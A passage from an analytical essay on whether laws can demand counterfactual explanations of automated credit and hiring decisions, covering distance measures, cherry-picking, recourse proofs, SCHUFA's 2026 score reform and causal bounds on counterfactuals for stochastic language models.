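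The argument from responsibility is limited in a different way, because it establishes who must supply a counterfactual but not whether anyone can. If there were no definite answer to what would have changed a decision, making the bank responsible would not create one, and the bank would have to stop using the system. Some supporters would be happy with that, but it would be a defeat for Wachter and colleagues, who recommended counterfactuals partly to avoid a ban on standard methods.

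### What consumer advocates and lawyers have asked for

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, a January 2026 position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), does not directly support this position, because it never mentions counterfactuals. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, asks the EU for guidelines on Article 86 that ensure explanations let consumers recognise possible breaches of the law and complain to a market surveillance authority. It says consumers should learn the system's purpose, which of their data and other inputs it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

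Counterfactuals would help with part of this. If a job applicant would have been hired with a later graduation year, that is evidence of age discrimination. But the breaches BEUC has in mind include biased data, poor validation and a lack of effective human oversight. Our loan applicant could receive many true counterfactuals about income and missed payments without learning whether anyone had validated the system. BEUC wants people to be able to contest decisions, but it asks for information that counterfactuals can't provide.

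*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that advocates of explanations often hope they will also make algorithms easier to oversee and regulate. Wachter and colleagues were more modest about their own proposal, accepting that individual counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias and may be insufficient when people need to know how the whole system works.

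Some lawyers specifically recommend counterfactuals. Mostowy (2022) counted them among the explanations most likely to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, three years before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the judgment as treating counterfactuals as an adequate response to black boxes, so that the GDPR "may require" them. But Radtke also ties this part of the judgment to the odd facts of the case, in which a good score had led to a refusal, and says only that counterfactuals may become suitable more widely. Another way to comply could be to give limited access to the decision-making tool, which is close to Stewart's proposal.

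Loredan thinks that contrastive explanations, which compare the decision with a more favourable one and can include counterfactuals, may become the favoured method under the GDPR. One reason is that the European Data Protection Supervisor found that users tend to prefer them. Loredan's other reason, that the Court found them particularly "appropriate", is weaker because it relies on the press release, and the judgment only leaves a national court free to accept a counterfactual. The dissertation's model letter lists the most influential features alongside the counterfactual, which is probably wise.

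Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) likewise reads the judgment as envisaging counterfactuals, but warns that for black-box models they may be slow and expensive to produce and still only approximate. These lawyers all treat counterfactuals as a promising way to comply with the GDPR, but none shows that counterfactuals are the only way.

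### Several true answers at once

The bank's refusal has at least three true counterfactuals. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of €40,000, with three years in the job, or with no missed payment. Having several does little harm to the aim of changing one's situation, because the applicant needs only one route to a loan and is better off with a choice. The aim of understanding is only partly met, because an applicant who receives only the first counterfactual learns something true but may conclude that the refusal was all about income.

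Sending only one counterfactual most weakens the applicant's ability to contest the decision. Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error. Only the third counterfactual would lead the applicant to it, so a bank that sent one of the others would be truthful but leave the error in place. To prevent this, the bank would have to cover every input that might be wrong or let the applicant choose what to test. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals. This helps, but it conflicts somewhat with their argument about trade secrets, which assumes a limited number of counterfactuals.

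For a simple rule, the limit would have to be very low. Suppose an applicant knows that the bank adds up points, and that raising their income by €10,000 to €40,000 or their time in the job by two years to three would each be just enough. They can then infer that the bank gives those two changes equal weight, so two answers have revealed the relative weight of two of the three inputs. A handful of answers from a large language model would reveal almost nothing about its billions of weights, though perhaps something about the bank's instructions to it. On this point, the case for counterfactuals is stronger for general-purpose models than for simple scorecards.

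### Which premises are claims of fact

The claim that companies should answer for the systems they choose is moral and political, so no experiment can refute it. Most of the other premises are factual, including one about how people interpret the explanations they receive. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who assumes that a counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older. The bank's statement was true, but she has understood it as a promise about the future, and it may no longer hold by then if the model uses age.

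| Factual premise | Aims that depend on it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can find a valid change at reasonable cost | All three | Searches on real CVs and letters usually fail, or find only trivial changes of wording |
| The system that made the decision is still available for testing | Contesting, and checking any answer | Providers withdraw models before applicants can complain |
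| The answer stays true until the person applies again | Changing | Routine updates make earlier answers false |
| People can make the stated change without disturbing other inputs | Changing | Lenders again refuse people who followed the advice |
| People understand the statement as the company meant it | All three | Recipients regularly take it for a general rule or a promise |
| A useful number of answers does not expose trade secrets | None directly, but companies' main objection returns without it | Outsiders reconstruct a lender's criteria from the explanations it sends |

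## The case that the demand has no single right answer

The applicant in our example would have got the loan with a higher income, a clean payment record or more time in the job. If the bank sends only one of these answers, it has to choose, because its scoring rule doesn't determine which one to send. Sceptics conclude that no single counterfactual explanation is the right one, and that a duty to provide one gives power to the company that picks it. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan set out much of this case in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They criticise both counterfactuals and the principal reasons required by American credit law for mentioning only a few inputs.

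### Hidden assumptions

A counterfactual is useful as advice only if the person can make the change it describes. People can raise their income by changing jobs, working more hours or waiting for a raise, and each of these may affect other inputs. A new job would reset our applicant's time in the job, while waiting would increase it. After another year with the same employer, the applicant would need an income of only €35,000, so a target of €40,000 in the letter would have been too high.

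Such advice also treats the loan as the applicant's only goal. Barocas and colleagues mention a worker who would like to move to a job with better health insurance. If the lender recommends staying longer in the current job, following that advice could leave the worker worse off, even with the loan. The lender's calculation also leaves out the many other reasons the worker would welcome a raise.

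Advocates of counterfactuals tend to assume that the model will stay the same, although lenders routinely retrain theirs. They also tend to assume that moving in the recommended direction always helps, but a model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell applicants how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most without mentioning how to qualify for a cheaper one.

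Most of these problems make a counterfactual worse advice but do not make it false. The remaining assumption, that a lender can compare euros with years on a single scale, matters more here because it determines which counterfactual is nearest.

### The choice of distance

Barocas and colleagues object to scaling each change by its typical spread in the lender's data, because one lender's data might equate an extra year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. Suppose that three banks use the same scoring rule but have different customers:

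| Bank | Typical spread (income; missed payments; years in the job) | Distance to €40,000 | Distance to no missed payment | Distance to three years in the job | Answer the applicant hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10,000; 1; 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Three years in the job |
| B | €25,000; 1; 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Income of €40,000 |
| C | €10,000; 3; 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No missed payment |

The applicant and the rule are the same in every row. Only the banks' other customers differ, and they don't affect how hard it is for this applicant to get a raise.

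Barocas and colleagues think that a sensible measure of distance would reflect how much money, effort or time a change would take. But the same change can be easy for one person and ruinous for another. To find out, a lender would have to ask about people's health, families and plans, invading their privacy in order to respect their autonomy. The right measure also depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant as advice, easy changes should count as near. But if it is meant to show what counted against someone, a measure based on difficulty could hide the most important fact, such as their race, because they can't change it.

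For people who want to contest a decision, nearness may be the wrong test. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant called Kenji who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision on the basis of race, even if the extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure. They also point out that advising people and helping them contest a decision usually require different counterfactuals. Advice is about things people can change, while a complaint of discrimination is usually about things they can't, such as race, sex or age. If so, even a perfect measure of distance would not produce one answer that served both aims.

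### Counterfactuals about race and sex

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" has a clear meaning, though it seems like the most valuable thing a refused applicant could learn. To assess it, we have to imagine a Nora who has a different ethnicity but is otherwise the same. They argue that this fits only the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If historical events and political power created racial categories, it is unclear what it would mean to change Nora's category while keeping the rest of her life the same.

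They also think similarity between possible worlds is too vague to settle such questions. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may well be true, but a world after a nuclear war is drastically different from ours. A theory based only on the most similar worlds could therefore give the wrong answer.

Kasirzadeh and Smart call for developers to use counterfactuals cautiously, not to stop using them. They offer ten questions that developers should answer first, such as what they take race to be and why they regard the worlds they compare as similar.

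A regulator can avoid part of this objection by asking about the file instead of the person. Anyone with access to the system can check the claim "If the ethnicity field had contained a different entry, the system would have approved the loan" without first deciding what ethnicity is. But an application letter has no ethnicity field, and a language model might respond to Nora's surname, her school or her voluntary work for a Latino community group. Somebody has to decide which of these to change, and that decision depends on what they think ethnicity consists of. The objection is therefore stronger for general-purpose models than for systems with a fixed list of inputs.

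### A conflict of interest

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting and want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one, since it knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Using a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person and no principled way to choose among them. A bank can therefore pick one that suits it without saying anything false.

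Whoever provides the explanation can even choose the measure of distance after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. If the bank prefers the explanation with the fewest changes, the best one raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. If it prefers the smallest total change after rescaling, the best one raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and adds a year to her age, for a total of 1.025 against 1.044 for the first explanation. Both measures are respectable, but only the first explanation shows that gender mattered. In the paper's experiments, auditors could rarely have distinguished this kind of selection from ordinary variation between methods.

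Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are unsuitable for the law's aims in adversarial settings, though still useful for debugging and research. They argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system's decisions directly. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that are interpretable by design, but knew of no research that had checked this.

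However, our bank's three-term rule is as interpretable as a rule can be, and it still gives three answers. The bank has to choose among them even though the rule isn't opaque. Opacity would make that choice easier to abuse, because applicants who don't know the rule would find it harder to work out the answers the bank left out.

The conflict of interest is also greater for some purposes than for others. Huang and Grote describe contesting a decision as adversarial, but note that the literature on recourse assumes a cooperative setting. A bank may be happy to tell people how to become good customers, though the interest rate example suggests that its advice can be self-serving too.

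### Remedies other than explanations

If explanations are this easy to manipulate, regulators could concentrate on the systems themselves. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) feared that the search for a right to an explanation would be "at best distracting" and at worst would create a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and the harm often falls on a group, which no individual can see from their own case. Edwards and Veale put more hope in certification schemes and in companies' GDPR duties, such as assessing the risks to people's data before processing it. They also wanted regulators and civil society groups to review whole systems for accuracy and bias. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they suggested moving towards a "right to better decisions".

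They still saw promise in explanations that let people explore how a system treats their own case, and they thought companies exaggerated the risk of people gaming the system.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, "if not impossible", to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) accepts that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but considers such cases too rare to support a right to one.

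Another option is for a person to take responsibility for the decision. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people a duty of consideration, which they sometimes violate by relying on automated systems. An official who reviews an applicant's file and gives reasons might fulfil this duty, but an audit can't easily do so because the duty is owed to the individual applicant. The official would also have to defend the rule behind the decision, whereas a counterfactual can truthfully describe a foolish rule without justifying it.

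Huang and Grote object that judging systems only as a whole takes away people's ability to act on their own behalf. An audit might correctly find that a system is 95 per cent accurate, but that finding would not help an applicant in the other 5 per cent. Human review could help, but the applicant would need to know what to tell the reviewer.

Huang and Grote suggest a simpler way than a counterfactual to catch clerical errors. The bank could show applicants the data it holds on them and ask whether the data are correct. This would work well for our bank's three inputs, but less well for thousands of records.

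### How a law could narrow the choice

Supporters of counterfactuals can reply that laws often settle questions that have no natural answer. A regulator could fix the measure of distance, for example by requiring all lenders to use the same national figures for the spread of each input. Banks A, B and C would then send our applicant the same letter. A weaker rule that only required each lender to register its measure in advance would still prevent it from switching measures to hide the role of gender. Hinns and colleagues recommend standardisation and procedural rules for this reason, instead of relying on auditors to catch cheating afterwards. Barocas and colleagues want companies, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations.

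A fixed measure gives the demand a definite answer, but that answer might not be useful. The measure can't reflect each applicant's circumstances, and Kenji might still hear only about the extra year of experience. It also works badly for free text. A regulator could define the distance between two letters as the number of changed words, but the legally correct explanation might then be that the applicant should have written "managed" instead of "led".

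A law could instead require several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. But a bank that must send five of 100 possible counterfactuals can leave out the ones it would rather not disclose. A stricter rule would require one answer for each input: the smallest change in that input alone that would have led to approval, or a statement that no such change exists. Our bank would have to send all three answers, and it would not have to compare changes in euros with changes in years.

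Such a rule would work for many narrow systems, though it would reveal a lot about a simple scorecard. It would also miss combinations of characteristics. Huang and Grote point out that an applicant might have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of another race. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. A language model that assesses letters has no list of inputs to go through.

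The most promising fix is to let people ask about a change they choose, as Stewart proposes for hiring tools. The question "Would I have got the interview if my letter hadn't mentioned my career break?" has a definite answer, even if for some models the answer is a probability, and nobody has to define the nearest counterfactual. The approach also suits free text, because the applicant can edit the letter. Huang and Grote also favour it, with a limit on the number of queries to protect privacy.

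Huang and Grote also accept that people may not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and he might not have realised that his condition was relevant to the tests. They therefore propose case workers to help people choose their queries, and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works on its own.

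Letting applicants query the system also partly concedes Bordt and colleagues' point, since applicants would test the company's decisions instead of relying on its explanation. An applicant who can test only their own file won't learn whether the system treats women worse on average, so regulators would still need the audits that Edwards and Veale recommend.

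## The case for demanding them only from systems built to give them

A regulator could require systems to be able to provide counterfactual explanations before anyone may use them to make decisions about people, just as a theatre owner has to include fire exits in the building plans. The demand would then be coherent because the law would bar systems that can't meet it from this use.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

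Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people who build opaque models and then try to explain them are solving the wrong problem. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. If clerks enter 1 per cent of the inputs wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of COMPAS files will contain at least one error.

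Rudin also argued that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", at least some of the time. She meant explanations that are simpler models imitating the original. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time misleads in the other 10 per cent. The objection is weaker against counterfactuals, because the company can check them on the real system. But if the model is opaque, the company can't know that its search for counterfactuals is complete.

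Rudin called it a myth that models must be complex to be accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. Greater accuracy is the usual defence of complex models. When she and her colleagues tried different algorithms on a fixed dataset to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more from being able to understand the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

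That evidence is eight years old, and the complex models in it were neural networks and large collections of decision trees, not language models that can process a whole application file. Three rules may not do as well as a language model when much of the useful information is in letters. For a loan decided on a dozen columns of figures, Rudin's claim remains plausible, because there is less for a complex model to find. A lender could test it by running both kinds of model on its own past loans, though it would know the outcomes only for people it had approved.

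### Working out the answer for a simple score

The bank in our example adds up points, so it can use the method of Ustun and colleagues. The bank first lists the changes an applicant could make, then gives each a cost, and then searches for the cheapest combination that leads to approval. If a is a set of changes and A(x) is the list of those open to a person with data x, the problem is:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a in A(x)

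Our applicant has 4 points and needs 6. The missed payment is in the past, so the bank leaves it off the list of possible changes. Suppose the bank considers raises of up to €15,000 and waits of up to two years. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of a change by how far it would move somebody up the ranking of the population. If someone earning €30,000 earns more than 40 per cent of people, and someone earning €40,000 earns more than 63 per cent, then a raise from €30,000 to €40,000 has a difficulty of 23 percentile points.

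| Permitted change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by €5,000 | 1 | 12 |
| Income up by €10,000 | 2 | 23 |
| Income up by €15,000 | 3 | 32 |
| One more year in the job | 1 | 15 |
| Two more years in the job | 2 | 28 |

Counting the option of leaving either input unchanged, there are twelve combinations, and nine of them gain at least 2 points. The lowest total is 23, for the €10,000 raise. A smaller raise together with one more year comes to 27. A score with many inputs has too many combinations to check by hand, but the problem can be written in a standard form, called an integer program, that fast software can solve. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the software took less than a tenth of a second per person.

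The applicant with the same income and job but four missed payments has −5 points and needs 11 more. The largest permitted raise and the longest permitted wait together add only 5, so the bank has proved that no combination on the list can work. If it had searched by trial and error, it could only have said that it hadn't found one that works.

Both results depend on choices the bank made. If it had allowed raises of any size, the second applicant would officially have a way to get the loan, at an income of €85,000. If it had measured the distance of a combination by its largest part instead of the total, the first applicant's best option would have been the €5,000 raise plus one more year, with a distance of 15. The method can list every answer, so a regulator could check whether the bank has left any out, but it doesn't remove the problem of choosing a distance.

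A simple model also doesn't guarantee that people can do anything about a refusal. Ustun and colleagues point out that a lender can take away people's last way to qualify just by moving the cut-off. The lender can check for this before using the model by calculating whether a sample of likely applicants would have any way to qualify.

### Proving that a person has no way to qualify

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of proof to models of any type. It begins with an invented lender that knows only whether its customers have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Of 150 people, 90 would repay. The most accurate rule approves everyone except the 42 who are 60 or older and have applied before, of whom only 15 would repay. Those 42 people can't become younger or undo their earlier application, so nothing they do will get them a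 loan.

In this example, accuracy and recourse do conflict. The 42 can't reach any other profile, so the lender could only help them by approving them as they are. That would reduce its correct decisions from 102 to 90 out of 150.

To detect such cases, Kothari and colleagues list every profile a person could reach, which they call the reachable set, and run the model on each. The profiles must be realistic. For instance, somebody who has held an account for two more years must also be two years older. The person has recourse if the model approves at least one profile, and has none if it refuses them all. If the list is too long to complete and the model has refused every profile tried so far, the method cannot determine whether the person has recourse.

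Many other methods can't prove that no acceptable counterfactual exists. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, train a neural network to generate counterfactuals and penalise it during training for suggestions that break such rules, such as earning a higher degree without getting older. This may produce sensible advice, but a counterfactual could still exist when the network fails to find one.

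Kothari and colleagues warn that a check based on constraints that apply to everyone can show that a model does harm but not that it is safe, because some people face additional constraints. Someone who cares for a sick parent, for example, may be unable to work extra hours that others could.

The method only involves running the model, which weakens the case for restricting decisions to interpretable models. If our bank gave a large language model nothing but the three inputs, the bank could test the same twelve profiles, running each 100 times to allow for chance, in 1,200 runs. But the method needs a limited list of inputs with a limited number of values, and an application letter has neither. If just twenty of its words each had one alternative, there would be more than a million versions to test.

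So the useful distinction for a regulator seems to be between systems with a short, fixed list of inputs and systems without one. Interpretability also helps, because it lets people work out counterfactual explanations themselves.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

A rule close to our bank's now exists on a national scale. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has data on more than 68 million people. It introduced a simplified score on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that the score has twelve criteria, down from around 100. Each criterion earns points, and SCHUFA says people can add them up themselves. The scale runs from 100 to 999. People can view their points online, and they now see the same score as the companies that request it.

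The criteria include missed payments, current loans, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, and time at the current address. Some count for much more than others. According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, a record without payment defaults earns up to 264 points, while having no instalment loans earns up to 61.

One criterion is the number of credit checks in the past twelve months by companies other than banks, such as online shops and phone providers. SCHUFA gives 99 points for none or one and no points for four or more, so a counterfactual can be calculated with one addition. Someone with a score of 695 and four such checks would have scored 794 with only one, which is in the top band (776 and above).

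American credit companies have long offered simulators that let people try out changes, such as paying off a card, but the results are estimates because the main scoring formulas are secret. SCHUFA used to have a simulator that asked seven questions and returned a rough rating. Published points are better than either because the person gets the actual answer.

However, the person wanted a loan, and the counterfactual only covers the score. A bank sets its own cut-off and usually considers other information, so SCHUFA's points don't show whether 794 would have been enough. Following the counterfactual as advice would mostly mean waiting for old checks to drop out of the count. Meanwhile, the person's accounts and address would also get older, so the score would probably not end up at exactly 794.

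The person may also be looking at a different score from the one the lender used. About a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores have moved to the new one, including eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest customers, and the rest have until the end of 2028. According to Hesse's summary of research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, SCHUFA also sells banks a separate mortgage score, requested about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get data from a pool of 40 further criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. Even if that is true, a transparent score gives much less protection if lenders can use a less transparent one for the largest loan most people ever take out.

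### What critics say about the new score

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. The vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose rating fell when the system changed, even though their finances had stayed the same. One had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. Others asked SCHUFA about their case and got only general information. The cases were selected because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are.

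A counterfactual could not settle some of these complaints. A person whose rating dropped overnight wants to know why the rule changed, but the points explain only the new rule. Other people understood the criteria and thought they were unreasonable. One asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old objected to losing points for the short histories that anyone that age would have. People could hardly have made such specific objections to a secret formula, so in a way these complaints support publishing it.

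The most worrying case for anyone who relies on explanations involves correcting data. One consumer found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address. The explanation had worked, in that he knew which record to dispute, but he could get it corrected only by supplying an official certificate that he would have to pay for.

Many people will never look up their SCHUFA score. Fiedler's *SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports a survey, published the day after the launch, which found that most Germans had never done so.

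German law has also moved towards disclosure. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that SCHUFA has had to reveal the main influences on its score since 20 November 2026. The vzbv had wanted credit bureaus to disclose the strength and direction of each factor's influence, which is more useful than a list of factors. It also questions whether the new rules will reliably cover every score. A month before this duty began, the Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes about SCHUFA's disclosures back to a court in Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the test, as in the EU court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, is whether the company using the score bases its decision decisively on it. A borrower may therefore have a stronger right to an explanation of the score when the bank considers little else.

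### What a short list of inputs costs

SCHUFA's mortgage score is some evidence that a simpler score may be less accurate. Banks presumably wouldn't ask for it if they thought the twelve criteria were enough. The evidence is weak, since banks may just be used to having more data, and it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. But if a simple score is less accurate, it harms borrowers as well as lenders, because some people who would have repaid will be refused and others will get loans they can't afford.

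Another drawback is that people adapt to a published rule. Sometimes the lender wants this, because an applicant who earns more is better able to repay. But people can also gain points without becoming more reliable. Kothari and colleagues note that in content moderation, the filtering of harmful posts, a model should leave some people without recourse, because otherwise they would learn to get around it. An investigator can also use their procedure to test whether people can get around a model, by listing tricks instead of honest changes and checking whether any of them works.

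In credit scoring, a bigger problem than fraud may be that people change their behaviour to protect their scores. Consumers told the advice centres that they felt pressure not to switch banks or phone providers, because they might lose points. Those who stayed for that reason would pay higher prices, and their bank would learn nothing about whether they repay their debts. A secret score could also penalise switching, but fewer people would avoid switching because of it.

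The most important drawback for general-purpose models is the loss of evidence that exists only as text. Suppose our applicant missed the payment during a long hospital stay and has a doctor's letter proving it. The bank's rule still takes off three points because it has no place for the letter. The same happens to a job applicant whose former manager wrote two pages about how she rescued a failing project. A language model could take both documents into account.

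Rudin would let a person adjust the result. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know this, so they can't easily correct for it. With a transparent score, the person in charge can see what is missing and correct for it. The bank's employee could decide to disregard the missed payment. But then the employee makes the decision, and the exact counterfactual describes only the score the employee started from.

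### Letting a language model supply the facts

A requirement like this comes close to banning general-purpose models from making decisions based on free text. Some supporters of interpretable models would welcome such a ban and say that companies lose nothing they were entitled to. The benefit to applicants is less clear, because an employer that can't use a language model may go back to a recruiter who spends half a minute on each CV and can't give a reliable counterfactual either.

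The ban needn't be complete. A language model could extract facts from the documents, and a simple rule could then make the decision. Our bank might have the model extract the salary, the starting date and whether the job is permanent from the employer's letter, and the rule would turn these into points. The bank would send the applicant the extracted facts together with the counterfactuals. If the model got the starting date wrong, the applicant could point to the right line in the letter. Neither the bank nor the applicant would need to know why the model had made the mistake.

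A short list of facts is better here because of the same arithmetic that counts against COMPAS. If the model gets 99 per cent of the facts right and its errors are independent, about 3 per cent of files with three facts will contain a mistake, compared with 11 per cent of files with twelve. Many of these mistakes won't change the decision.

The bank could add a field for the hospital letter, recording whether a doctor confirms that the applicant was in hospital when the payment was due. The rule could then ignore that missed payment. But the bank has to think of the field in advance, and it won't anticipate everything that can go wrong in people's lives.

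The extraction step can also easily end up making the whole decision. If one of the fields is "Is this applicant reliable?", the language model makes the decision and the simple rule only passes it on. The bank could still truthfully write that the applicant would have got the loan with a "yes" in that field, but the applicant would have no idea how to get one. A grade for job stability has a milder form of the same problem. One test is whether two careful people reading the same letter would fill in the field the same way. They would for a salary or a date, but often not for "leadership experience", where one might count running a youth football club and the other might not.

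By that standard, most of what a lender needs to know about an ordinary borrower can go into a simple rule. Employers would find this harder because they often want to know how well someone writes or whether a career makes sense as a whole. They could leave those judgements to people, or do without them when drawing up a shortlist.

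## What can and cannot be known about what would have happened

A bank and a loan applicant could agree on one change to consider, such as a second year in the job, and still have different questions about it. The applicant may want to know how the system would treat a file that showed the extra year or, if the system involves chance, whether this particular refusal would have been an approval. They may also want to know whether acting differently last year would have got them the loan, or which part of the model caused the refusal. Some of these questions have an identifiable answer, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possibility. For others, several answers fit everything that anyone could observe.

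### Running the system on a different file

If the system is fixed and doesn't depend on chance, running it on the altered file shows what it would have decided. This is also true of a language model if the bank has kept the same model, instructions and answer format, and has removed the rounding differences that Thinking Machines describes.

An applicant needs this kind of answer to contest a clerical error. If the missed payment never happened, correcting the file changes nothing else in the applicant's life, and running the system once on the corrected file shows what it would have decided.

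### Whether this refusal would have been an approval

Now suppose the bank uses a language model that refuses the applicant's real file in 70 runs out of 100. When the file shows two years in the job instead of one, the model refuses in 40. The bank ran the model once on the real file, and it refused. Would the model have approved the applicant in that run if the file had shown two years?

If the bank draws new random numbers for the altered file, the chance of approval is 60 per cent, because the model approves that file 60 times out of 100. But the applicant asked about changing one thing and leaving the rest as it was, and the rest arguably includes the random numbers used in the original run.

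We can divide luck into 100 equally likely states, each of which fixes the result for both files. The model refuses the real file in 70 of them and the altered file in 40. It can refuse both files in at most 40 states, so at least 30 of the 70 refusals would have been approvals had the file been altered. At most 60 would have been, because the model approves the altered file in only 60 states. The chance that this refusal would have been an approval is therefore between 30/70 and 60/70, or between 43 and 86 per cent.

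| How luck carries over | Both refused | Real refused, altered approved | Real approved, altered refused | Both approved | Refusals that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 43% |
| No connection between the two draws | 28 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 60% |
| As little overlap as possible | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 86% |

In symbols, if p is the probability of refusal for the real file and p′ the smaller probability for the altered one:

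(p − p′) / p ≤ chance that this refusal would have flipped ≤ min(p, 1 − p′) / p

Tian and Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000, and *Causality in the Can* (2024) writes them out. The bounds apply to the "probability of necessity", which, according to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), often matters in lawsuits about legal responsibility.

More runs can't show which row of the table is correct. A million runs would measure the 70 and the 40 more precisely, but those figures are the same in every row. An ordinary run shows the result for one file under one random draw, but not what the result for the other file would have been under the same draw.

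The computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal reasoning explains why. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the lowest level, association, as observing patterns in data. A bank could notice that applicants who earn €40,000 usually get loans, though they may also have been in their jobs for longer. At the second level, intervention, somebody changes the income in the file, leaves everything else alone and counts how often the model approves. The highest level, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened if something had been different in a case that has already been decided. Two systems can respond identically to every possible intervention and still differ at this level, so experiments alone can't settle such questions.

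The gap matters when somebody has to prove that a particular factor made the difference. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, mention medical malpractice cases, where a patient has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. A court that applied a "more likely than not" standard couldn't decide our applicant's case, because 50 per cent lies inside the range. It could decide if the change more than halved the probability of refusal, since the lower bound would then be above 50 per cent. When the applicant has three years in the job, for instance, the model refuses in only 20 runs, and the range is 71 to 100 per cent.

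The bank could also reduce the role of luck by running the model 101 times on every file and following the majority decision. It would then almost always refuse the real file, and would refuse the altered one only about 2 per cent of the time. The statement "we would have approved you with two years in the job" would therefore be at least about 98 per cent certain, whatever one assumes about luck.

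### Assuming that luck works in a certain way

To get a single figure from one run, we have to assume how luck carries over from one file to the other. Oberst and Sontag proposed such an assumption for medicine, to find patients who had died but would probably have lived under a different policy for treating sepsis. Their method uses the Gumbel-max trick, an established way of drawing at random. For each possible outcome, the software takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the outcome with the highest total. Over many draws, it picks each outcome as often as its probability requires. To work out a counterfactual, the software keeps the random numbers and replaces the probabilities.

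For our applicant's real file, the logarithms are −0.36 for refusal and −1.20 for approval, so refusal is about 0.85 higher before the random numbers are added. For the altered file they are −0.92 and −0.51, so refusal is about 0.41 lower. If the random numbers add 0.5 more to approval than to refusal, the result is refusal on the real file and approval on the altered one. If they add 1 more to refusal, the result is refusal on both. No random numbers can produce approval on the real file and refusal on the altered one, because the alteration lowers refusal relative to approval. The 30 states of luck that approve the real file must therefore also approve the altered one. The altered file is approved in 60 states, so the other 30 must come from the 70 that refuse the real file. The method therefore gives 43 per cent, the lowest figure possible.

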